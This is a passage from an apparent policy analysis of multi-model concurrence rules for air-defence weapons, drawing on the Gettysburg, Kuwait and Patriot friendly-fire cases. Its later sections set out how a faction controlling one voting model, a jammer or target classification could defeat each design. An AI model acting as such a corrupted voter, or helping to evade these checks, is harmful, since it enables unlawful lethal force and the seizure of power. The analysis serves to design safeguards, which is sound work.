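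In the experiments, trust rose as the threshold rose. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to 50 copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B and told them not to show their working. Trust rose from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on longer expressions. Copies of a smaller Llama model then extracted three findings from 500 clinical reports on heart patients. Trust rose from 94% to 98% for a measure of how well the heart pumps, from 85% to 94% for the narrowing of a valve, and from 70% to 93% for leakage through it. The group answered fewer questions at higher thresholds, a reduction the researchers call relatively modest.

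Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues recommend the method for work where some questions can go without an automated answer. Hospital work can meet this condition because a doctor can take the unanswered cases, but a ship with a missile seconds away often has nobody to take over. Defence against a slow drone could also meet it, since an officer has time to look, but defence against a supersonic missile could not.

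The researchers also distinguish two kinds of hard question. Bewildering questions lead to different wrong answers from voters, who therefore seldom agree, while deceptive questions draw voters towards the same wrong answer. If each voter independently picks that answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, three voters who all agree are right only 23% of the time. Requiring unanimity would still reduce the rate of wrong answers from 60% for a single voter to 22% for the group, but an officer would be mistaken to take the agreement as reassurance.

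A friendly jet that looks like a missile on radar is deceptive in this sense. A vote between "fire" and "hold" also has only one wrong answer, so voters who make an error all choose the same one, whereas in arithmetic they can give different wrong answers. This suggests that voting would improve weapons decisions less than the multiplication results imply, although trust still rose in valve grading, which also has only a few possible answers. All the voters in each test were copies of one model, so the results don't show how much variety models from separate developers would add.

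### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

The best-documented recent false shot was in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the Harry S. Truman. The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later, along with a short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

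The ship's systems for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. These included Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers, and Link 16, the data network over which ships and jets share their positions. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF display sometimes showed stale returns or failed to match them to the tracks that ships shared. The crew did not properly report these faults up the chain of command. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier.

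That evening the carrier launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The Gettysburg ran the group's air defence, but its crew had not helped plan the strikes, and Air Force Times reports that the air defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. Link 16 then failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* says the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air.

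As the jets returned, a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information center. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Some radio calls had gone unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The system showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown", and the crew identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

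Two other sources of information were weak at the same time. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A Hawkeye, the group's radar aircraft, had trouble with its radar.

The Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at each of two Super Hornets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw that explosion and then another launch. Their pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

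People elsewhere in the strike group had reason to suspect the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols, or "blue tracks", on what the crew had labelled a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the investigation found that the group's battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

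Investigators mostly blamed the captain, judging his decision to fire wrong given the information he had. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

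### What extra models would have changed

If the Navy had fed the cruiser's own tracks to three more models, even ones from different companies, all three would have received an object marked "unknown", with no friendly IFF reply and no reliable position report over Link 16. The IFF flaw was a common-cause error that extended well beyond one ship, so even a vote among several warships might have repeated it.

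The models could still have used the track's height, speed and course, because a jet preparing to land on a carrier slows down and follows a predictable path. If the developers had included landing aircraft in the training data, a model might have rejected the shot on those grounds alone, though much would have depended on how good the track was so soon after the radar returned to full coverage.

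A second model with separately sourced data would probably have done more. The Washington Times reports that the operators should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. The carrier's records of which aircraft had yet to land would have been an obvious source, since the cruiser's crew believed that all of them were already aboard. The blue tracks suggest that the strike group's staff had the correct identification by about the time of the first launch. A model using the carrier's display would have had data that justified rejecting at least the second shot, and perhaps both.

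That model would still have needed a working link to the cruiser, on a night when Link 16 kept failing. If the system defaulted to "hold" when a vote was lost, it would have spared the jets but could also have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the cruise missiles that arrived the same night. Voice radio was working, but it is much slower. Buying models from different companies is easier than finding sensors and links that fail independently. On the Gettysburg, IFF, Link 16, the main radar and the Hawkeye were all impaired within a few hours, for at least partly unrelated reasons.

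The strike group's watch was already, in effect, an informed second voter, but its silence counted as consent because the cruiser was free to fire unless someone told it to stop. If the second shot had needed separate approval, the same silence would have prevented it. The Navy's summary also cites as a cause a "lack of forceful backup", its term for subordinates failing to challenge a superior's mistake. A model would contradict a captain without the reluctance a junior officer might feel, which is a real advantage if the model has better information than the captain.

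### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The largest recent loss to friendly fire came on 2 March 2026, two days into the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the loss of three F-15E fighters to Kuwaiti air defences. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely.

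People at first suspected a Patriot battery. Videos then appeared that seemed to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shooting down an F-15E at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) thought the footage was probably genuine but could not confirm it. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong target, although even that seemed barely plausible. An accidental launch could explain one loss but not three. Another fighter pilot suggested that the Kuwaiti might have deliberately attacked an ally, which TWZ found hard to believe.

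Later reports have not settled the cause. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots told state television that they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15s (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with an initial report, had said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three, but Binnie noted that this account was still uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses and gives no cause.

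Whether a concurrence rule would have helped depends on the cause of the incident. If ground controllers passed on a false identification, models that received it too would probably have approved the shots, while a model that examined the fighter's own infrared picture might not have. If the pilot acted deliberately, this is the kind of misuse the rule is meant to stop. In either case, the vote would have had to control the fighter's missiles, because a vote at a ground battery could not have stopped the pilot from firing. Until investigators publish a cause, the incident is weak evidence for or against the rule.

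The incident does show that false shots remain a problem, and it was not the last one in this war. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding that Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. CENTCOM is still investigating.

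### Iraq in 2003 and the break-even point

Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

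A voting model would have examined only the shots that Patriot proposed, a much narrower job than judging all those flights. Patriot left nearly every friendly aircraft alone without help. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles in the sky by more than 4,000 to one. Among the engagements that went ahead, nine proposals were right and two targeted friendly aircraft, an error rate of nearly one in five.

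Adding a second model that independently catches nine in ten wrong shots and wrongly refuses 2% of right ones reduces the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down from 2 to 0.2. It also leaves an expected 0.18 of the nine missiles unengaged. The vote therefore prevents ten false shots for each missile it leaves unengaged, so it is worth having unless an unengaged missile does more than ten times as much harm as a false shot.

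Two adjustments make the comparison more realistic. Some of the missiles that the model refuses to engage would have got through anyway, and the delay may cost the defence its second shot. The vote then pays for itself if

*W* × *c* × *A* > *N* × [*r* × (1 − *g*) + (1 − *r*) × *s* × *d*] × *M*

where:

- *W* is the number of wrong shots proposed without the vote, *c* the share that the vote catches, and *A* the harm from each false shot
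- *N* is the number of real missiles, *r* the share that the vote wrongly refuses to engage, and *M* the harm from each missile that gets through
- *g* is the chance that a missile gets through without the vote
- *s* is the share of engagements in which the vote costs the defence its second shot, and *d* is how much that raises the missile's chance of getting through

The left side is the harm the vote prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. In the earlier ship example, *g* was 9%, and losing the second shot raised it to 30%, so *d* is 21 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative for Patriot. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

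| Case | False shots prevented | Extra missiles that get through | The vote pays if *M* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, no second shots lost | 1.8 | 0.16 | 11 × *A* |
| Iraq, second shot lost in one engagement in ten | 1.8 | 0.35 | 5.2 × *A* |
| Iraq, second shot always lost | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 × *A* |
| Iraq, no second shots lost, but half the wrong shots come from faults that also mislead the second model | 0.9 | 0.16 | 5.5 × *A* |

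Three people died in the two aircraft, an average of 1.5 per aircraft. If the vote never prevented a second shot, it would save lives overall unless each missile that got through killed more than about 16 people. A missile could kill that many in a crowded barracks but would kill nobody in open desert. If the vote always prevented the second shot, the threshold would drop to between one and two deaths per missile, and few commanders would then accept the rule.

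The 90% catch rate is the most doubtful number in the calculation. The second model would have to achieve it on tracks that had already misled Patriot, which are probably harder than average. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF equipment of the time performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because its data links could not reliably match tracks from different sensors. A second model at the battery would therefore have had little independent information. In both Iraq and the Red Sea, the main weakness was identification, which more software reading the same data does little to improve.

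Whether agreement is worth the delay also depends on the number of real threats. Air Force Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack US Navy forces since October 2023. If each attempt had required one shot, and the two missiles fired at the Super Hornets were the only false shots, the same second model would have prevented 1.8 false shots and let through 3.6 more missiles or drones. The vote would then have reduced total harm only if a hit on a ship did less than half as much harm as a false shot. A cruise missile striking a destroyer would almost certainly do more harm than that, although many of the threats were drones and a ship's guns might have stopped some of them.

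A two-of-three quorum changes this result. If three models each catch 90% of false shots and block 2% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, the quorum catches 97% and blocks only 0.12%. Over the 200 attacks, it would have prevented 1.9 false shots and let through 0.2 more missiles or drones, so it would have done more good than harm unless a hit did more than nine times as much harm as a false shot. Unanimity would have prevented almost exactly 2 false shots but let through nearly 11 more missiles or drones. The quorum's advantage depends on the models catching different mistakes, and they might have caught none with the tracks that the Gettysburg's crew had that night.

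## Ways to keep agreement without waiting for it at the moment of firing

A vote delays a shot only if the weapon has to wait for it. The models could instead vote before any target appears or while the interceptor is in flight, or the rule could require fewer approvals when time is short. Each option weakens the check, because the models can't assess the actual target, they vote after the weapon has fired, or fewer of them have to approve the shot.

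### Agreement in advance

The models can approve a permission in advance instead of each shot. An officer drafts the permission, which states what weapon may fire, at what class of target, in what area, how many times and until when. The models check whether the officer has the authority to issue it and whether, for example, airliners are due to cross the area. If enough of them approve, they sign it digitally. A gate at the launcher, which the combat system can't override, checks the signatures. The weapon then fires on its own at any track that fits the limits until the permission expires.

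Crews already write most of such a permission when they enter their firing rules into Aegis. The crew must also turn a "fire integrity switch" from non-firing to firing before the system can fire, even in its most automatic setting, which Rear Admiral Druggan called "auto special" at a CSIS event. A navy could have the models vote when the crew turns that switch. The captain would presumably still answer for the shot, since Druggan said that captains are accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship.

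A July 2022 U.S. Army manual on short-range air defence describes something similar on land. A commander declares a "weapons control status" for an area and time. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Today one commander can move a unit from tight to free. This design would also require several models to approve the change.

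The gate compares a track's speed, height and position with the limits in well under a millisecond, so almost no delay remains at the moment of firing. But a threat that no permission covers still needs a new vote, and so does every renewal. If each vote has a 1% chance of failing, a ship that renews its permission every hour has an 11% chance of at least one failure in 12 hours. Starting each renewal early would leave time to repeat a failed vote.

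When the models grant permission in advance, they never check the actual target, so anyone who controls the combat system can fire at whatever they can make fit the description. A shorter permission puts fewer aircraft at risk. If 30 airliners cross the area every hour, a 12-hour permission exposes 360 of them to a classification fault, compared with 30 for a one-hour permission. A cap on the number of shots limits the damage more directly, but a cap of four would also stop the ship from firing at a fifth missile until the models voted again.

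### Firing first and confirming in flight

In this design the interceptor launches as soon as one of three models approves. The other two judge the same track during the flight, and if both object, the gate sends the interceptor a self-destruct command.

If every abort arrived in time, the results would match those of a two-of-three quorum, because a shot would reach its target only if at least two models approved it. With the error rates used earlier, at least one model approves 3% of wrong shots, and objections from the other two would reduce the share that gets through to 0.03%. If one abort in ten failed, about 0.32% of wrong shots would get through, roughly 11 times as many.

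The launch waits only for the first approval. The time left for objections depends on the interceptor's flight. If the target is at range *R* when the interceptor launches and flies straight towards it, and an abort takes time *a* to work, then:

veto window = *R* / (*v_t* + *v_i*) − *a*

The table uses the speeds from the earlier missile example and allows 1 s for the abort. The jet flies at 0.25 km/s.

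| Target when the interceptor launches | Interceptor's flight | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile at 17.2 km, the earliest launch | 9.8 s | 8.8 s |
| Supersonic missile at 3.9 km, the last useful launch | 2.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Friendly jet at 17.2 km | 15.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Friendly jet at 3.9 km | 3.4 s | 2.4 s |

The window is longer for the jet, and a friendly jet is the kind of target the veto is meant to save. But the veto may stop being useful before impact, because the crew may eject first. The pilot of the first Super Hornet that the Gettysburg targeted heard the missile explode after his parachute had opened, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). An abort after he ejected would have come too late to save the aircraft.

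People were much too slow to use the window that night. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late for the call to help. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The Washington Times says the second missile deactivated before impact, while the jet's crew told investigators they saw it explode in the water. Neither account mentions an abort command.

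The better precedent is Patriot's 2003 shootdown of a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track, and a battery in automatic mode fired at it. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but found the F-18. An Army board concluded there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Models that kept checking whether the track still behaved like a ballistic missile might have detected the error, but only if the evidence had reached them within seconds.

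Any system that can abort good interceptors can also be used to disarm the defence. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) describes a US missile defence test in June 2017 in which a sailor controlling a data link marked the incoming target as friendly, causing the interceptor to destroy itself. An attacker who controlled two of the three models could abort every shot. An attacker who wanted a false shot to succeed would need one corrupted model to approve the launch and a jammer to block the abort command. That command also has to be "hold fire", which in the Army manual means stopping missiles already in flight if that is technically possible, rather than "cease engagement", which lets them continue.

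An in-flight veto doesn't work for guns. Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made naval gun, has a range of 2 km and fires 4,200 rounds a minute, according to Watts and Bode. At 0.8 km/s, a shell takes 2.5 s to cover that distance, so an objection could stop the gun but not the shells already in flight, which could number up to 175. The models would do better to vote during the 5 to 6 s Goalkeeper takes to respond to a target.

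A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly. An objection raised after firing could still lead to the beam being switched off before it burned through a drone, but it would come too late if a flash had already blinded a pilot. Jamming also takes effect at once, and it may block the radio link that would carry the objection.

### A fast model with slower reviewers

Another option is to let a small, fast model approve shots and have slower, more capable models review them afterwards. If two reviewers object to a shot, the fast model loses its authority and the next shot needs a full vote. This works with guns and lasers too, because the objection applies to the next shot.

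The remaining delay is the fast model's response time, perhaps a quarter of a second. Lin and Wang set a rule that an answer based on older information never replaces a newer one. A weapon would need an exception to this rule, because an objection that the target is a friendly jet stays valid for as long as the system is following the same aircraft, while one based on the target's position soon goes out of date.

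The design gives up any slower check on shots fired before the first review arrives. Suppose a battery has four launchers, each able to fire every 2 s, and a review takes 3 s. The battery can fire eight shots before the reviewers can object. Engineers could limit this by allowing only two unreviewed shots at a time, but against 20 drones the battery would then fire its last shot after 27 s instead of 8 s.

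Revoking authority works best against a fault that keeps producing bad shots. The Gettysburg fired at the second Super Hornet about a minute after the first, and a reviewer with the carrier's data might have intervened before the second shot. Revocation is much weaker against plotters who need only one shot, for instance at an aircraft carrying the head of government. They would have to corrupt only the fast model, and the reviewers would revoke its authority too late to matter to them.

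An enemy could also try to provoke a revocation. If a decoy persuaded the reviewers that the fast model had fired at an airliner, the defence would have to wait for full votes for the rest of the raid. Waiting for votes is still better than switching the weapon off, so a revocation should restore the vote and leave the weapon able to fire.

### Thresholds that depend on the target and the time left

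A rule can also require different numbers of approvals in different cases. The system classifies the target, estimates the time left and looks up how many models must approve. One approval might be enough for an object on a ballistic path towards the ship, while a crewed aircraft or anything on land would need all three.

Armies already use this approach to decide who may authorise a shot. The Army manual allows different levels of command to control fire against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, drones, aeroplanes and helicopters. In dangerous conditions, commanders can delegate the decision as far down as the leader of a single air defence team.

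The delay depends on the number of approvals. With the three models that each averaged 1 s earlier, and assuming that all of them approve, these are the waits that 99 votes in 100 would stay within:

| Approvals required | Wait that 99 votes in 100 stay within |
|---|---|
| One of three | 1.5 s |
| Two of three | 2.8 s |
| All three | 5.7 s |

A ship that detects the supersonic missile at 18.5 km has 5.6 s, which is enough time for two approvals but not quite enough for three. Even with more time, requiring two approvals would be better against a missile, because requiring all three blocked nearly 6% of correct shots in the earlier calculation.

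Misclassification is the main weakness of a rule that requires fewer approvals to fire on missiles. In the two 2003 Patriot shootdowns and on the Gettysburg, the system or its crew mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, so the rule would have required fewer approvals in all three cases. In the Tornado's case, the false label did make firing permissible as self-defence.

Rare misclassifications can cause most of the wrong shots. Suppose three independent models each approve 1% of wrong shots, and the system puts one friendly aircraft in a thousand into the class that needs only one named model's approval. For the other aircraft, all three models must approve, and they do so for one wrong shot in a million. Overall, 11 wrong shots in a million are approved, and ten of those involve the misclassified aircraft. The rate would probably be higher in practice, because a track that misled the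 system might also mislead the model.

Drones and crewed aircraft often fly in the same airspace. The US F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 went down after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces in the area, according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The military has not said what the attacking aircraft took the F-16 for.

A faction that controlled classification could deliberately misuse the lenient class. Druggan said that Aegis has preset rules for identification as well as for firing, so someone could change what counts as a missile without changing the firing rules. Definitions can also be too broad. The Army manual describes Group 3 drones as normally flying below 18,000 feet at less than 250 knots. Many helicopters also fly within those limits, so a class defined by height and speed alone would include them.

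To prevent this, the models could vote on the classification too, but that would bring back some of the delay. Engineers could instead reserve the single-approval class for targets whose speed and path no aircraft could match, and require two separate radars to confirm each target. That would help with false tracks like the one in 2003, provided the same interference didn't affect both radars. According to the Army manual, advanced jamming can give radar operators a false location, speed and height.

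### What happens when votes are missing

A timeout default limits the delay of any vote, but its designers have to choose the deadline as well as what happens then.

The mathematics of when to stop waiting comes from Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They studied software that asks a more capable decider for an answer and takes the decision back at time *T* if none has come. In slightly simplified notation, the expected value of this strategy is:

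∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*Q_v* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q_d* − *W*(*T*)]

*p*(*t*) is the probability that the answer arrives at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that it has not arrived by *T*. *Q_v* is the expected quality of the better decision, *Q_d* is that of the default, and *W* is the loss from having waited. If *Q_v* and *Q_d* stay constant, waiting another second is worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer in that second, multiplied by *Q_v* − *Q_d*, exceeds the loss from waiting.

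For the ship in the main example, *W* stays level until 7.4 s, when the ship loses its second shot, and jumps again at 15.7 s, when it loses its last. The deadline should therefore fall just before one of those moments. Stopping at 5 s would exclude later votes with no benefit.

Scerri and colleagues also learned from a real system, a set of software assistants that scheduled their research group's meetings. At first, an assistant could wait indefinitely for its user's answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had each assistant decide for itself after five minutes, and one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. In the solution, the assistants planned several steps ahead and could take actions that gained time with little disruption, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. A ship can't delay a missile, but launching a decoy at the deadline would similarly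 reduce the harm of holding fire.

If a shot is equally likely to hit a missile or a friendly aircraft, firing by default does less harm when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *A*

where *q* is the chance that the target is a real missile, *M* the harm the missile would do, and *A* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If *M* is ten times *A*, firing is better whenever *q* is above 9%, which seems to favour "fire" for most warships under attack.

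That reasoning assumes votes go missing by accident. Plotters could jam the links only when a friendly aircraft was in the weapon's sights, and *q* would then be close to zero in the cases where the default applied. If the default were "hold", they could instead jam a loyal battery and fly past it.

A strict "hold" can prevent units from firing in time. After the F-18 shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there was often too little time to get authorisation against ballistic missiles, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage.

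Lowering the quorum when links fail is also unsafe. If the rule accepted one approval whenever two models were silent, an attacker who controlled one model could jam the other two and fire. Running the models beside the launcher and connecting them by cable would protect against radio jamming, but not against someone who controlled the site.

According to the Army's manual, a unit that has lost all contact with higher headquarters decides for itself under the latest published rules of engagement. A concurrence rule could likewise fall back on the last permission the models had signed, until it expired. An enemy could then not disarm the defence at once by jamming the links, and plotters could not fire outside limits that several models had approved. Plotters could still misuse the permission within those limits, so the value of this fallback depends on what the permission allows.

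### A drone swarm over a capital

Suppose two people claim to have won a presidential election. A faction supporting one of them controls a jammer, one of the three voting models and the combat system of the capital's air defences. Radar detects 20 drones 6 km from parliament, flying towards it at 40 m/s. They could belong to a foreign attacker, the faction itself or loyal forces coming to protect the legislators. Meanwhile, the rival claimant is leaving the city by helicopter.

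The setting is plausible, since short-range air defences already protect Washington, according to the Army manual. Coordination may be poor even in peacetime. David Shank told The War Zone that, in his opinion, the use of a counter-drone laser in El Paso "wasn't coordinated at all" between US government departments.

The drones need 150 s to reach parliament, so models that took half a second per drone could vote on all 20 in turn within 10 s. Avoiding the wait for a vote matters only if the drones drop between buildings and reappear 500 m from a gun, which then has at most 4.6 s to fire.

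A permission signed before the dispute would let the guns fire within that deadline. It would also let whoever held the battery shoot down loyal drones, because the description "small drone near parliament" fits both sides' drones. If the permission had expired, the models would have to decide which claimant could lawfully request a new one. They might refuse both, which would leave the guns unable to fire during a foreign attack. Short permissions that covered only a few streets and excluded crewed aircraft would at least protect the helicopter, as long as the faction couldn't pass it off as a drone.

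An in-flight veto would help only with missiles. An interceptor flying at 0.9 km/s would reach a drone 5 km away in 5.3 s, leaving 4.3 s for objections. If the faction fired at the helicopter from 3 km, the loyal models would have about 2 s to object, and the faction's jammer might block the abort. Even a successful abort would scatter debris over the city.

With a fast model and slower reviewers, the danger would depend on which model the faction controlled. A faction that controlled the fast model could shoot down the helicopter before the reviewers objected. If it controlled one of the reviewers, the other two models would still be honest, and it could not revoke the fast model's authority by itself because that would require two objections.

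Varying the approval threshold by type of target would be worse if firing on a drone needed only one model's approval. The faction could relabel the helicopter as a large drone and have its own model approve the shot. It could also protect its own drones by labelling them as crewed aircraft, which can be fired on only if every model approves, and having its model refuse.

The timeout default would determine what happened once the faction started jamming. If the default were "fire", the faction could shoot down the helicopter without any model's approval, and if it were "hold", the faction's drones could reach parliament. If the default were to fall back on the last permission, the guns would keep working for up to, say, an hour, and the outcome would depend on whose drones were in the air.

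To defend a capital, it is probably safest to require a full vote before launching any missile or firing at anything that might be crewed, and to give guns short-lived, narrow permissions to fire at small drones. The default for crewed aircraft should be to hold fire, and if the links fail, the guns should rely on their advance permission. Some drones may get through under this arrangement. A warship far from land could reasonably rely much more on advance permission, because its guns would be of little use in a coup and hundreds of people aboard could die if it fires too late.

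| Design | Delay left before firing | What a usurper needs for a false shot | What can stop a justified shot | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in advance | Under a millisecond | A valid permission and a track that fits it | An expired or overly narrow permission | Short-range guns on warships |
| Veto in flight | The first approval | One corrupted model and a blocked abort | Two corrupted models, or a false abort | Long-range interceptors with a reliable link |
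| Fast model with slower reviewers | About a quarter of a second | A corrupted fast model, for the first few shots | A corrupted fast model, until reviewers can restore a full vote | Long raids with many similar targets |
| Variable thresholds | About 1.5 to 6 s, depending on the approvals needed | One corrupted model and control of classification | A label that demands unanimity, and one corrupted model | Targets whose speed and path no aircraft could match |
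| Timeout default of "fire" | Up to the deadline | Jammed links and a plausible track | Enough refusals before the deadline | Ships far from civilian and friendly aircraft |
| Timeout default of "hold" | Up to the deadline | As many corrupted models as the quorum | Jammed links | Crewed aircraft and targets on land |
| Timeout default of the last permission | Up to the deadline | Jammed links, a valid permission and a track that fits it | Jamming that outlasts the permission | Defences that expect jamming |

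## Whether competition would remove the agreement requirement

A military could adopt any of these designs in peacetime and abandon it in the first month of a war. People who expect this usually argue that a force that waits for votes might lose to a rival whose weapons fire without them, so competition would lead every force to stop waiting.

### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two rival militaries each decide whether to keep the vote or drop it. If both keep it, call the result zero for each. Four expected values describe how the other outcomes differ:

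- *g* is what a side gains from speed if it alone drops the vote
- *f* is what a side loses by falling behind if it alone keeps the vote
- *a* is the harm a side does to itself by dropping the vote, mainly through extra false shots
- *e* is the harm those extra mistakes do to the other side

If both sides drop the vote, neither is faster, so the only remaining effect is the accidents. The table gives one side's payoff, with an example where *g* = 6, *f* = 8, *a* = 2 and *e* = 3.

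| | Rival keeps the vote | Rival drops the vote |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps it | 0 | −*f* − *e* = −11 |
| This side drops it | *g* − *a* = 4 | −*a* − *e* = −5 |

If its rival keeps the vote, a side gains by dropping it when *g* is larger than *a*. If its rival has dropped the vote, a side gains by dropping it when *f* is larger than *a*. Both sides therefore drop the vote if *a* is smaller than both *g* and *f*, and neither drops it if *a* is larger than both. In the example, both drop it and end at −5, although both would have had 0 if they had kept it. The harm to the other side, *e*, makes that outcome worse but does not affect either side's choice.

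If *a* lies between the two, say at 7, each side does best by copying the other. A military that trusts its rival to keep the vote keeps its own, and one that expects to fall behind drops it. (If *g* were the larger of the two, one side would drop the vote and the other would keep it.)

Rivals also meet more than once, so each can threaten to drop the vote for good if the other does. The threat works if each side values the next round at no less than (*g* − *a*) / (*g* + *e*) of the current one, which is 44% in the example. But each side must be able to tell when the other has dropped the vote. Nobody outside a ship can see whether its combat system waited half a second for votes, and a software update could remove the wait overnight.

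The Pentagon seems to believe that *f* is larger than *a*. ARI reads the Pentagon's strategies under two administrations as treating AI adoption as a race, in which moving slowly is worse than moving before the safety problems are settled. ARI accepts part of this reasoning, because the side that observes, decides and acts faster in a contested engagement has an advantage.

Research on escalation mostly concerns the harm from accidents. In a wargame published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Some of that harm falls on the side that caused it, which raises *a* and strengthens the case for keeping a check. A government that underestimates this harm to itself will drop the vote too readily.

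### The incoming missile sets the clock

The game assumes that a side benefits from being faster than its rival, but a ship under missile attack needs to respond before the missile arrives.

The ship in the earlier supersonic example had 7.4 s for a vote before it lost its second shot. If the models vote in half a second, dropping the vote gains the ship almost nothing, so *g* is close to zero. The enemy's missiles arrive no sooner if the enemy stops using votes in its own air defence, so *f* is also close to zero. Even a small reduction in accidents is then enough reason to keep the vote, whatever the enemy does. If the vote blocks so many good shots that it does more harm than good, the navy should drop it, but competition would not be the reason.

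A rival can still remove the slack by building faster missiles. The next table varies only the missile's speed and keeps the detection range, interceptor and 10 s for other steps from the earlier example.

| Length of the vote | Missile speeds at which the vote costs the second shot | Missile speeds at which the vote costs the only shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.08 to 1.10 km/s | 1.86 to 1.94 km/s |
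| 5 s | 0.92 to 1.10 km/s | 1.38 to 1.94 km/s |

A half-second vote changes the number of shots only in two narrow speed ranges, whereas a 5 s vote does so over much of the range between 0.92 and 1.94 km/s. At speeds below each of these ranges, the ship has time for the vote, and at speeds above it, the ship would have lost the shot even without a vote. Uncertainty about detection range would make these limits less exact, but commanders would still have far fewer reasons to switch off a fast vote than a slow one.

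Larger salvos use up slack differently, by creating a queue for decisions. If the models take half a second per missile and assess them one at a time, the decision on the fifteenth missile comes after 7.5 s, too late for the ship to take a second shot at it. The decision on the thirty-second comes after 16 s, too late for any shot. More processors would let the models assess the missiles at the same time, and a navy can probably add processors more cheaply than a rival can add missiles.

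A navy short of time could save much more by shortening the other 10 s. However, better radars and launchers are expensive and take years, while an officer can remove the vote in an afternoon. The navy may therefore remove the vote first, even where it contributes least to the delay.

The race argument is stronger when each side is trying to shoot first. If two armed drones meet at close range, half a second may decide which survives, so a rival that drops its vote puts the other side at a disadvantage. The argument is weaker for a planned strike on a headquarters, because the planning takes far longer than the vote. Strikes on missile launchers that are about to fire or drive away fall between these two cases. Competition would probably remove the vote from close combat between drones well before it removed it from a warship's defences. That is a problem for the coup-prevention argument,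 because armed drones are among the weapons plotters would most want.

### Patriot from 1991 to the aftermath of 2003

A military gave up a check on the Patriot missile system and then restored it, although that check was a person's approval rather than a vote between models.

Despite the Army's early guidance against automatic mode, crews switched it on against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdowns. The Army came home very pleased with Patriot, although scientists later disputed how many Scuds it had hit. That satisfaction turned into complacency and then into reliance on automatic mode.

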